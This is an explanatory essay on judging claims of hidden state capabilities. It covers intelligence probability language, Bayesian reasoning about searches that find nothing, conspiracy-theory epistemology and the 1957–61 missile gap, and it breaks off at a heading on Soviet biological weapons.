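# Weighing claims about secret state capabilities, and what past cases teach about estimating hidden AI progress

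## What a claim of a hidden capability says and how evidence bears on it

A hidden capability is something a state or organisation can do but has not disclosed. Claims about such capabilities have a mixed record. In the late 1950s US intelligence credited the Soviet Union with far more long-range missiles than it had. The Soviet Union did, however, run a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that bans such weapons. In 2002 US agencies judged that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles of them after the 2003 invasion. The CIA's MKUltra programme spent years looking for drugs and techniques to control the mind and never found a reliable one. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography (a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key)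 some years before academics published it. People now make similar claims about artificial intelligence, saying that China's is further along than outsiders can see and that AI companies keep models far more capable than those they sell.

### Four questions in one claim

The claim "They have a secret weapon" combines four separate questions. Does a programme exist, meaning an organised effort to obtain the weapon, which may succeed or fail? Does the weapon work? Has the state deployed it, meaning put a working version into service in some quantity? Has anyone used it?

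Suppose an agent reports that a state has hired two hundred engineers to build a device that stalls aircraft engines from the ground. The next spring, an airliner loses both engines near that state's border. The two events may be unconnected. Suppose also that half of such programmes yield a working device, that half of the working devices enter service, and that a state with one in service has a one in five chance of using it on a civil aircraft. Then even if the programme certainly exists, the chance of such use is only 5%. An analyst who first thought the programme 30% likely to exist should have put the chance of use at 1.5%. If the agent's report raises the probability of the programme to 90%, the chance of use rises to 4.5%. The figures are invented, but as long as each later step could fail, use is less likely than the existence of the programme.

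Inference works much better in the other direction, from use to the other questions. Wreckage that proved the device had brought down the airliner would answer nearly all four questions at once. Some doubt would remain because a state can use a single prototype without deploying anything, and can buy a weapon abroad without a programme of its own.

US agencies judged separately whether a foreign weapon existed and whether anyone had used it when they assessed Havana syndrome, the headaches, vertigo and other symptoms that US officials have reported since 2016 and that the government calls anomalous health incidents. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), which the government has since recalled, reported that most agencies thought foreign responsibility very unlikely. One agency saw a "roughly even chance" that a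 foreign actor had used a novel weapon or prototype on a small number of people. Another gave the same odds that a foreign actor had *developed* one, but thought it unlikely that anyone had deployed it in the reported incidents. "Deployed" there is closer to "used" in the sense above. Both agencies had low confidence in these judgements. Lillis and Marquardt also pointed out, in their CNN article *New intelligence suggests ‘Havana Syndrome’ possibly caused by foreign weapon*, that having a capability does not prove that anyone used it.

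### How intelligence agencies state uncertainty

"Roughly even chance" and "low confidence" are technical terms used in intelligence estimates, which are formal judgements about things that nobody in the agency directly knows. The best known kind in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the joint judgement of the intelligence agencies.

The vocabulary grew out of trouble with ordinary words. *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, by Smith, who helped produce them, explains that under the early convention "probable" meant a chance of about 60 or 65%, while "possible" gave no probability and only flagged something worth bearing in mind. Drafters did not always keep to this. The estimate of 19 September 1962 discussed at length whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba, which it was already doing. The text never said that Moscow would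 probably refrain, but by Smith's account it left that impression. Robert Kennedy later wrote that it had ruled the missiles out "without reservation". Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimating office, had by then long wanted something stricter. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he argued that estimators must decide how likely an event is, then find language that conveys exactly that judgement.

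The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the current rule in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive ties each phrase for likelihood to a percentage range.

| Phrase | Equivalent phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
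| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Very unlikely" covers probabilities up to one in five, so a reader who takes it to mean "no" has misread it. "Unlikely" covers probabilities up to almost one in two. Analysts do not always use the scale. One practitioner, writing in The Cipher Brief, called it restrictive and cumbersome and estimated that analysts consult it less than 30% of the time. Using a standard phrase also does not make the underlying probability accurate. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes a long dispute on that point. Many political psychologists hold that national security officials claim too much certainty, while other scholars think a professional culture that punishes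 risk leads them to claim too little.

Alongside the probability, analysts give a confidence level (low, moderate or high), which grades the basis of the judgement. Under the directive, it can reflect the logic and evidence behind the judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's grasp of the topic. Agencies want both scales because two judgements can have the same probability but rest on very different evidence. If a coin has landed heads in about half of ten thousand tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is about 50%, with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger's sealed box might also put the chance that it contains a coin at 50%, but with low confidence, and one look inside would change that estimate completely. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the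 two.

They blend them anyway. The 2007 estimate on Iran, which the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* examines, opened with the judgement, made "with high confidence", that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. That wording rates the basis for the judgement but gives no probability. The sentence also answers only the first of the four questions, and for one moment, yet it seemed to undercut both the case for military action and the campaign for sanctions.

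Some of the confusion comes from the two measures themselves, likelihood and confidence. A research paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government school for intelligence officers, pointed out that they draw on the same things, so some pairings make no sense. An analyst can reasonably report with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because a weak basis cannot support near-certainty. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence levels without explaining them, and the first version of the directive, in 2007, did not define them either. Agencies settled on three levels but disagreed about the criteria.

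Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* proposes dividing "confidence" into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information might move the judgement. For hidden capabilities, the last is usually the most useful because it helps a decision-maker decide whether to wait and look again. Their earlier paper, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, examines the debate among US officials in spring 2011 over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Estimates of the probability ran from 30 or 40% up to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. The paper argues that a decision-maker can always condense such a range into a single number, which is clearer.

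### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Bayes' rule tells an analyst how far to move that number when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 30% becomes odds of 3 to 7. The rule then reads:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)**

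The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a state buys specialised pumps, and the purchase is three times as likely with a secret programme as without one, the ratio is 3, and odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 7, or about 56%. If the purchase is just as likely without a programme, because a dairy industry needs the same pumps, the ratio is 1 and the purchase should not change the odds, however suspicious it looks.

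Most of the time, though, the analyst has looked and found nothing. Call the prior probability that the programme exists *p*. Call the detection probability *d*: the chance that the search would have found evidence if the programme existed. Assume for now that the search never raises a false alarm. If there is a programme, the search comes back empty with probability 1 − *d*. If there is none, it always comes back empty. So the likelihood ratio is simply 1 − *d*, and in terms of probability:

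**new probability = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)**

Suppose *p* = 0.3. If the search had a 60% chance of finding a real capability, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.12 / 0.82, or about 0.15. If it had a 10% chance, the probability falls only to 0.27 / 0.97, or about 0.28. A failed search is stronger evidence against the capability when the search was more likely to find it. "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore right only when *d* is close to zero.

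The value of *d* depends on the programme's signature and on collection. The signature is the observable trace that a programme of a given size should leave, such as construction, power use, tests and purchases. A uranium enrichment plant needs buildings, electricity and thousands of machines, whereas a few mathematicians need an office. Collection is the gathering of raw intelligence by satellites, intercepts, agents or open sources. It matters because an agency can't detect a signature that none of its sources cover.

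Analysts often go wrong through mirror-imaging, the assumption that another state will act as their own would in its place. They look for the programme their own engineers would have run and miss one that follows a different plan. Mirror-imaging can also lead them to infer capabilities that do not exist. Smith thought the inflated Soviet missile numbers rested mainly on what the best US experts believed a country could build in the time available.

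Adversaries can also distort the evidence through denial, which hides true evidence, and deception, which supplies false evidence. The directive lists both among the things that affect how far to trust a source. Denial lowers *d*, so an empty search proves less. Deception breaks the assumption of no false alarms, so a successful search proves less. If a search detects a real programme 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none, a find multiplies the odds by 12 and raises a 30% suspicion to 84%. If a boastful government plants enough false signs to push the false-alarm rate to 30%, the same find only doubles the odds and raises the suspicion to 46%.

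### Why nobody knows the detection probability

Engineers can test a radar by flying aircraft past it and counting how many it detects. Intelligence agencies can seldom test themselves this way. They can count the programmes they found and those that came to light later in other ways, but the best-hidden ones are missing from both counts, so the record overstates how good the agencies are at finding secret programmes.

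Two agencies can thus weigh the same lack of evidence differently. In the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023), the earlier of the two recalled documents, most agencies relied on the breadth of the search, which covered hundreds of incidents and in some key cases had comprehensive information about the site. One agency judged it only "unlikely" that an adversary was responsible, with low confidence, because US intelligence had failed to detect some adversaries' activities before. Both sides agreed that the search had found no culprit, but the dissenting agency assumed a lower *d*. *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* (Lillis) reports that the government's 2026 memo recalling the assessments accused them of limiting collection to protect a conclusion that "relied on absence of evidence".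 By the formula, limiting collection is the serious part of that charge, because relying on absence is legitimate when the search was good, and limiting collection makes the search worse.

Uncertainty about *d* also makes a second empty search by the same method less informative. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the agency's method is excellent (*d* = 0.9) or nearly blind (*d* = 0.1). The first empty search has the same effect as if *d* were the average, 0.5, and lowers the probability that the programme exists from 30% to about 18%. A second lowers it only to about 15%, whereas it would have fallen to about 10% if *d* were known to be 0.5. The second search adds less because the first miss suggests that, if the programme exists, the method is probably nearly blind to it. Ten more satellite passes over the same site may therefore be less informative than one defector's account.

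### When concealment explains everything

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a believer can answer every failed search by saying that the programme is better hidden than anyone thought. Philosophers have studied this response in the literature on conspiracy theories. *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*, by Dentith and Keeley, traces the modern debate to a short passage by Karl Popper. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Popper thought that conspiracies occur but seldom succeed, since few things turn out as their planners intend. Charles Pigden answered in the 1990s that this argument has no force against the less extreme theories, as Hagen (2022) explains in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*.

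*Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999), the philosophy paper that shaped the later argument, defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of events that gives a significant causal role to a small group acting in secret. It asks whether a general test can identify the conspiracy theories that nobody should believe. Such theories rely on what Keeley calls errant data, the facts that the official account ignores or that would contradict it if true. Keeley remarks that they are also the only theories whose supporters treat evidence against them as evidence for them.

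Keeley thinks it is a mistake to object to such a theory on the usual ground that it is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against it. Falsifiability suits natural science, where things may be hard to detect, as neutrinos are, but do not try to avoid detection. Richard Nixon did try to avoid detection over Watergate, as did Oliver North, the White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair who helped to fund Nicaraguan rebels against the will of Congress. Investigators who had dropped their suspicions when the first search found nothing would have been wrong.

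Keeley thinks the flaw is the growing scepticism a theory needs as time passes without proof. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, one theory held that a federal firearms agency had known of the plot and covered up its failure to stop it. The FBI investigated and reported no such thing. To keep the theory, believers had to include the FBI in the cover-up, and then the reporters who had found nothing. Each addition makes the theory less probable because more people must keep the secret. Believers end up distrusting every institution that could have settled the matter.

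Keeley concedes too much in saying that a lack of evidence ought to count in a theory's favour if someone really is hiding the facts. Concealment can explain why evidence is missing, but it does not ordinarily make the missing evidence a reason to believe the theory. The earlier 30% suspicion could be divided into a 20% chance of a programme that a search would probably find (*d* = 0.9) and a 10% chance of a very well hidden one (*d* = 0.05). After an empty search, the first falls to about 2% and the second rises to about 12%, because the findable version has become much less likely. The total still halves, to about 14%. A lack of evidence would raise the total only if it were *more* likely with a programme than without one, which is occasionally the case. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and rightly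 concluded that the work had gone secret. He could infer this because he knew roughly how much an open field would publish.

If the believer says that no search could ever find the programme, *d* is zero, and the formula returns *p* unchanged however many searches there are. The claim is then untestable, so its probability can never rise above its starting value.

None of this justifies dismissing all such claims, because some states do conceal things on a large scale and for a long time. One popular conspiracy theory mentioned in Keeley's 1999 paper is that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, monitors and records all transatlantic communications. That goes further than anything later proved, but the agency did secretly surveil millions of people for more than ten years, as Philosophy Talk's *Conspiracy Theories* notes. Keeley also argues that modern bureaucracies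 leak too much to keep an explosive secret for long, and the agency is a counterexample. Philosophers still disagree about the starting point. Most now favour particularism, which judges each theory on its own merits, while Boudry's *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (2022) defends suspicion towards the whole class. Much of this disagreement is about the value of *p* in the arithmetic, and a state's history of concealment is fair evidence for setting it higher.

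A claim stays testable if the people making it commit, before the search, to what would change their minds. The directive asks analysts to name indicators that would alter their judgement. In the 2023 assessment, analysts said they would reconsider if doctors identified a syndrome linked to the victims, or if someone found a device that caused the injuries and that an adversary had fielded at the time. Anyone who asserts a hidden capability can likewise say what signature it should leave, which kind of collection should have picked that up, and how long a search without a detection would change their mind.

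## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The missile gap was the belief, widespread in the United States between late 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the Americans were. An ICBM carries a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour, and neither side had a defence against it. US agencies were right that the Soviet programme existed and that its missile worked, but they overestimated how many missiles it would deploy. At one point they expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 500 ICBMs in service by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

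### How the estimates rose and fell

Between October 1954 and March 1957, US intelligence analysts expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth, as Garthoff points out in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and on 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. That December the US intelligence agencies issued a special estimate. Parkinson and Potter treat it as the start of the controversy in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history. Its drafters thought the Soviet programme might be running on a "crash" basis, and they expected the first missiles in service by mid-1959 at the latest and 500 about two years after the first.

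A similar scare about Soviet bombers had just faded. From 1955 to 1957 US agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers. By studying the aircraft factories, CIA analysts showed that the "bomber gap" was exaggerated. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, argued at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the alarm then moved from bombers to missiles, while the figure stayed at 500. Nearly everyone in the agencies assumed that Moscow wanted the ability to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. When the bombers failed to appear, they concluded that Moscow must be getting that ability some other way.

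Over the next two years the estimators pushed the dates back a little. In February 1960 they issued National Intelligence Estimate 11-8-59, their first forecast of the probable build-up in launchers. Launchers matter more than stored missiles because a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat. The second column gives the real numbers, which analysts worked out later in the 1960s.

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
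|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate for mid-1961, when the supposed danger was greatest, was at least 35 times too high. The Air Force's figure for that date was within the range that the other agencies accepted. Its figures for 1962 and 1963 were the worst, but the exaggeration did not come from the Air Force alone, as people tend to remember.

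By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a range, and their next estimate set out three possible Soviet programmes, with 36 dissenting footnotes. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, preferred one that reached 400 ICBMs by mid-1963. The Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200. In June 1961 the majority thought that 50 to 100 launchers were already in service. On 21 September the agencies cut that to between 10 and 25 in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which the State Department has published, and expected no marked increase in the following months. Even this was too high, but the same estimate forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the real number was 91.

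### What analysts saw and what they inferred

In February 1961 Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimates, dictated a briefing note for Dulles to use with Congress. The CIA kept the unpublished draft in a file called *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Kent wrote that the agencies were on fairly firm ground about development and testing, because they had detected virtually all successful ICBM and space launches. He called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers for these, but thought he had no choice, because the Soviet ICBM was the one threat that the United States could not answer.

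The United States had solid evidence about Soviet missile tests because they can be detected from far away. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David 2020) describes how American stations in Turkey intercepted Soviet radio traffic and used radar to track missiles launched from Kapustin Yar, the range for shorter-range missiles. In 1955, intercepts revealed construction at a second site, Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and a U-2 spy plane photographed it in August 1957. In 1959, an outside panel of missile experts, chaired by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, correctly estimated that the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, weighed 500,000 pounds and had a 6,000-pound warhead.

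Launch sites were much harder to find. They could be anywhere in a country of 22 million square kilometres that kept foreigners out of most of its territory. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, President Eisenhower approved each U-2 flight himself, often refused, and stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. No U-2 returned even to Tyuratam until 1959.

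So the estimators had to infer how many missiles the Soviet Union was deploying. They reasoned that a country that kept testing a reliable missile meant to deploy it. Next they considered how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and based the low end of the 1960 forecast on one plant and the high end on two. Finally, they estimated how many missiles Soviet planners would want by calculating the number needed for various strategic purposes. In the foreword to the estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*, the drafters warned that these calculations were especially sensitive to differences between their own assumptions and those of Soviet planners.

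The first step failed because the SS-6, though an excellent space rocket, was a poor weapon. It was huge, needed elaborate support facilities, and burned a supercooled propellant that crews could not leave in the missile for long. US analysts later concluded that sometime in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and press on with a smaller, more practical successor. The tests continued, but they no longer implied a large deployment.

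In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer, reviewed the episode for the agency's leadership. He wrote that the estimators had no firm evidence that Moscow was deploying missiles, but decided that this "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". In the terms of the previous section, they treated the detection probability as close to zero. That was a reasonable starting point, since the US could not effectively watch most of the Soviet Union. But they had some evidence that the detection probability was higher, and the programme smaller, than they thought.

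When the Hyland panel met in August 1959, one of its listed questions was whether US intelligence collection could detect evidence of Soviet ICBM deployment or production if such evidence existed. In November 1958, after ten Soviet ICBM tests, its members had expected the total to reach 30 to 40 by the following July, but by August 1959 there had been only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, and that Moscow could deploy only about ten missiles in the short term. But it still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 in service by late 1962. The shortfall in tests had changed its view of the programme's pace much more than its view of the force's eventual size.

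Soviet engineers paused ICBM testing for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the pause suggested unsolved problems, while the Air Force argued that the engineers had finished and that deployment was under way. Both readings were possible in 1959, but only the Air Force's implied that there was more evidence to find, because launch sites should have begun to appear if deployment had started.

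Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, and his colleague Edward Proctor asked American contractors what it took to build US missile bases, then scaled the answer to a force of 500 missiles. Inlow concluded that the Soviet Union would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, and many factories to deploy that many. Gaps in U-2 coverage could explain why nobody had photographed a launch site, but not so easily the lack of any other sign of work on that scale, such as the movement of men and materials.

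Inlow's argument was also a kind of mirror-imaging, because he assumed that Soviet engineers would need roughly what American ones needed. Stoertz listed the thin American experience with missiles among the causes of the wrong estimates. But the assumption was safer for construction than for strategy, because launch pads in both countries need much the same concrete, roads and power, even if their generals may want quite different things.

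The agencies also went through the suspected sites one by one. The Air Force had used a long list of them in a briefing but had not shared it with the interagency missile committee. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to request it formally from his own service. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, classed none as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and rated the rest doubtful or negative. One of the four possible sites, Plesetsk in northern Russia, was in fact an SS-6 site and held all four operational launchers.

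### What the empty search was worth

The agencies never published a calculation of how far this should have moved an analyst who believed in the large force, and the one here is only an illustration. The joint estimate for mid-1961 centred on about 170 launchers. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), analysts had identified 18 real Soviet ICBM complexes by October 1963, with about 220 launchers finished or under construction, or about 12 per complex. At that rate, 170 launchers would need about 14 complexes.

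Suppose that the U-2 had a 15% chance of having photographed any given complex. That figure is a guess, since Parkinson and Potter record only that large areas remained uncovered. Suppose also that the chances are independent, so that photographing one complex says nothing about whether the aircraft caught another. The chance of missing all 14 is then 0.85 multiplied by itself 14 times, or about 10%. An analyst who began with a 70% belief in the large force should, by the formula for an empty search, have cut it to about 19%:

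**0.7 × 0.10 / (0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3) ≈ 0.19**

Even with 15% coverage, a search has many chances to find part of a large force. But this one had an 85% chance of missing a single complex, so it did little to rule out a token deployment, which is what the Soviet Union actually had.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Missile complexes need railways and suitable ground, so builders may cluster them in one region. If all 14 lay in one region that the aircraft had either covered completely or not at all, the chance of missing them all would be 85%, and the 70% belief would fall only to about 66%. With three separate clusters, it would fall to about 59%.

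Planners sent the U-2 to places that other sources had already made suspicious, which should have raised the chance of a find above the share of territory covered. But Eisenhower rejected or rerouted many flights, so coverage was poor wherever the political risk was highest. Interpreters could also fail to recognise a site in the photographs. If they recognised a half-built complex only half the time, the chance of finding each complex would drop to 7.5%, and the belief would fall to about 44%.

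These versions give probabilities from 19% to 66%, and an analyst in 1960 could have defended several of them. None raises the probability above 70%. Yet between February and August 1960, after the review of the 95 sites had found no operational ICBM outside the test range, the Air Force raised its projection for mid-1963 from 640 to 700. Its generals believed that collection was missing critical evidence. This belief could justify discounting the empty search almost completely, but not raising the projection.

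### Khrushchev's boasts and American interests

In February 1959, while US analysts were searching for Soviet missiles, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Inlow and Proctor, who later did much to correct the estimates, accepted mass production as a fact in a paper that June. In August 1960 US intelligence agencies still judged that series production had probably begun in early 1959, but admitted they had no direct evidence of its rate.

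Khrushchev was bluffing because he was weak. Timothy Naftali, who has studied the Soviet records, said at the library's event that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to hold down military spending in favour of consumer goods, and feared that Washington would exploit his weakness if it learned of it. The historian John Prados added that Moscow had a spy, William Whalen, a US Army colonel who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and had access to the national estimates. Khrushchev could therefore find out what US intelligence believed as he planned his bluff.

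Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles should have counted for little as evidence of how many he had. A leader with hundreds would boast to deter an attack, and a leader with four would have at least as much reason to, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. But not everything he announced was false. In January 1960 he put Soviet military manpower at 3,624,000, about 700,000 below the American estimate. The CIA pressed the US armed services to justify their higher figures in detail, found that in many cases they could not, and concluded that his number was substantially correct.

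The US Air Force had money at stake. It operated the bombers and most of the long-range missiles, so a larger Soviet force strengthened its case for more of both. Its generals said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy the US retaliatory forces, and influential senators, including Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy, backed them. All three were Democrats, and the missile gap helped them attack a Republican administration. As a candidate, Kennedy blamed the gap on complacency and penny-pinching. As president, he joked to his defence secretary, in a secretly recorded conversation, that he was one of the patriotic and misguided men who had spread the myth.

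These interests explain why the estimates differed better than they explain why they were all too high. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for the same budget, gave the lowest and most accurate estimates. Yet even they projected in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have about 50 ICBMs by mid-1961, more than ten times the real number. The CIA, which had no bombers or missiles to buy, also gave estimates that were much too high.

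Prudence was a more general cause of the overestimates. Garthoff says estimators leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. But a president can choose to insure against 500 missiles while believing that 500 is unlikely. If the estimate already includes that caution, he can't tell how likely the danger is, and he may add a safety margin of his own. Garthoff adds that the estimators hardly ever considered that American reactions to an inflated threat might lead Moscow to build more.

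British analysts had raw intelligence very similar to the Americans', possibly the same, but estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately, so the evidence alone did not determine the American figures. For most of the period, though, the British did poorly at estimating the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that threatened Britain itself. Analysts in the two countries began from different assumptions about Soviet behaviour, and both intelligence establishments were slow to revise them.

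### How the gap closed

Three developments between August 1960 and the summer of 1961 settled the question. The most important was satellite photography. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, whose route would have taken it over Plesetsk and over Yur'ya, where a new missile complex was under construction. That ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In August, Corona, a secret satellite that dropped its exposed film back to earth, returned its first usable pictures. That one mission produced more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were coarse at first but improved, and by the summer of 1961 interpreters could see that many suspected ICBM sites were something else or had barely been started.

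Corona settled the question that the U-2 could not because it raised the chance of detecting missile complexes across the whole country. In the earlier illustration, raising the chance of photographing each complex from 15% to 50% cuts the chance of missing all 14 from one in ten to about one in 16,000. Even if the complexes lay in just three clusters, each with a 50% chance of being photographed, the chance of missing them all would be one in eight.

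The second break came from an accident. On 25 October 1960 Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to the Tyuratam test range from Moscow and from Dnepropetrovsk, a centre of missile manufacture, and that the range then stopped testing for three months. Agents later reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds. Analysts slowly worked out that a different ICBM from the SS-6 had blown up during its first launch attempt. Test flights in February and March 1961 confirmed that the new missile existed, and US agencies named it the SS-7. The estimates had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely, but it had little reason to do so if a replacement was coming soon.

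The third source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who made contact with the CIA and British intelligence in August 1960 and met their officers in April 1961. In a report of 16 May he called the missile gap a hoax and described the Soviet ICBM programme as practically nonexistent, though he warned that many missiles would come eventually. His word alone would not have been enough, because he might have been a double agent. But the photographs and the pattern of flights also pointed to a small force, and because each source could mislead for a different reason, it was unlikely that all three were wrong in the same direction.

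The estimators still took months to accept the conclusion. In June 1961 they wrote that the lack of evidence might mean either poor coverage and good Soviet security or a small deployment, and did not choose between them. The Hyland panel met again in early September, after photographs from June and July revealed two ICBM complexes, and concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 operational launch pads. The September estimate followed within weeks. The Air Force dissented again, predicting that Moscow would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap.

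### Errors in the other direction

Even during the missile gap, US agencies underestimated the Soviet Union's medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In 1960 they expected it to deploy about 250 launchers for these missiles and then stop, but it built 709. Garthoff thinks the main fault was mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders saw things as Americans did. American planners cared most about the intercontinental balance and regarded Europe and Asia as peripheral, but Soviet leaders had hostile nuclear forces stationed close to their borders. In 1963 the estimators admitted that they still found it hard to understand why Moscow wanted so many missiles aimed at Europe.

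After 1961 they began to underestimate ICBMs too. Satellites now gave them accurate counts of what existed, and their forecasts for the next year or two were good. Their longer forecasts were much too low:

| Estimate of | Forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

In 1964 even the Air Force, whose dissents were usually on the high side, forecast only 600 to 900 Soviet launchers for mid-1970. The drafters believed that a few hundred protected missiles would be enough to deter an attack and that Moscow would not try to match the Americans. Photographs can show what a state has built and, because new launchers took about a year and a half to finish, some of what it will have soon, but not decisions its leaders have yet to make.

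In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter used the pattern to attack a popular theory of the arms race, in which Americans always exaggerated the Soviet threat and then built weapons to meet the exaggerated threat. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the defence secretary's annual statements to Congress. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the real number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure nine times. For ICBMs, the midpoint averaged 67% of the real total. These totals made the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because they included launchers that already existed or were under construction. The Soviet Union built, on average, three times as many additional launchers as the midpoint forecast.

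Wohlstetter blamed an overreaction to the embarrassment of the missile gap, together with the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders held an American theory of deterrence. He also thought that observers had mistaken pauses in construction, perhaps caused by bad weather or a change of model, for signs that the build-up was ending.

Later official histories support Wohlstetter's main finding. The CIA's own volume on the estimates, *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, acknowledges that the projections of the 1960s failed to recognise the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile numbers. Garthoff finds the mistake hard to understand, since the United States, which also wanted to deter an attack, was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. Wohlstetter's count is limited because it starts in 1962, just after the missile gap overestimate, and because its 51 forecasts are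 not independent tests, since most relied on the same few assumptions. It does refute the claim that Americans *always* overestimated. Wohlstetter himself held that officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low and sometimes correctly.

In 1976, partly because of the run of low forecasts, George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let a panel of outside experts known as Team B see the same secret data as the official estimators and write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic aims. Several members of the president's intelligence advisory board had pressed for this because they thought the estimates too complacent. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority, which it might expect to reach within ten years and could use to challenge the West directly. Critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, soon leaked the gist of its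 findings to the press.

Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. The panel expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. It overestimated the accuracy of the newest Soviet ICBMs and predicted a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It saw no sign that economic limits were slowing the military build-up, although Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending and would hold it down for nine years. Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who led the panel, continued to defend its work.

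One of Team B's arguments concerned a possible Soviet method of finding submarines without using sound. US intelligence had no information that the Soviet Union was developing one, and Team B treated that lack of information as ominous. This went further than the estimators of the 1950s, who had claimed only that missing evidence of launch sites did not show that there were none, and who knew that the Soviet Union had tested a missile. Team B had no evidence of a test or a site, and the threat never materialised.

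## Soviet biological weapons: Sverdlovsk, yellow rain and Biopreparat

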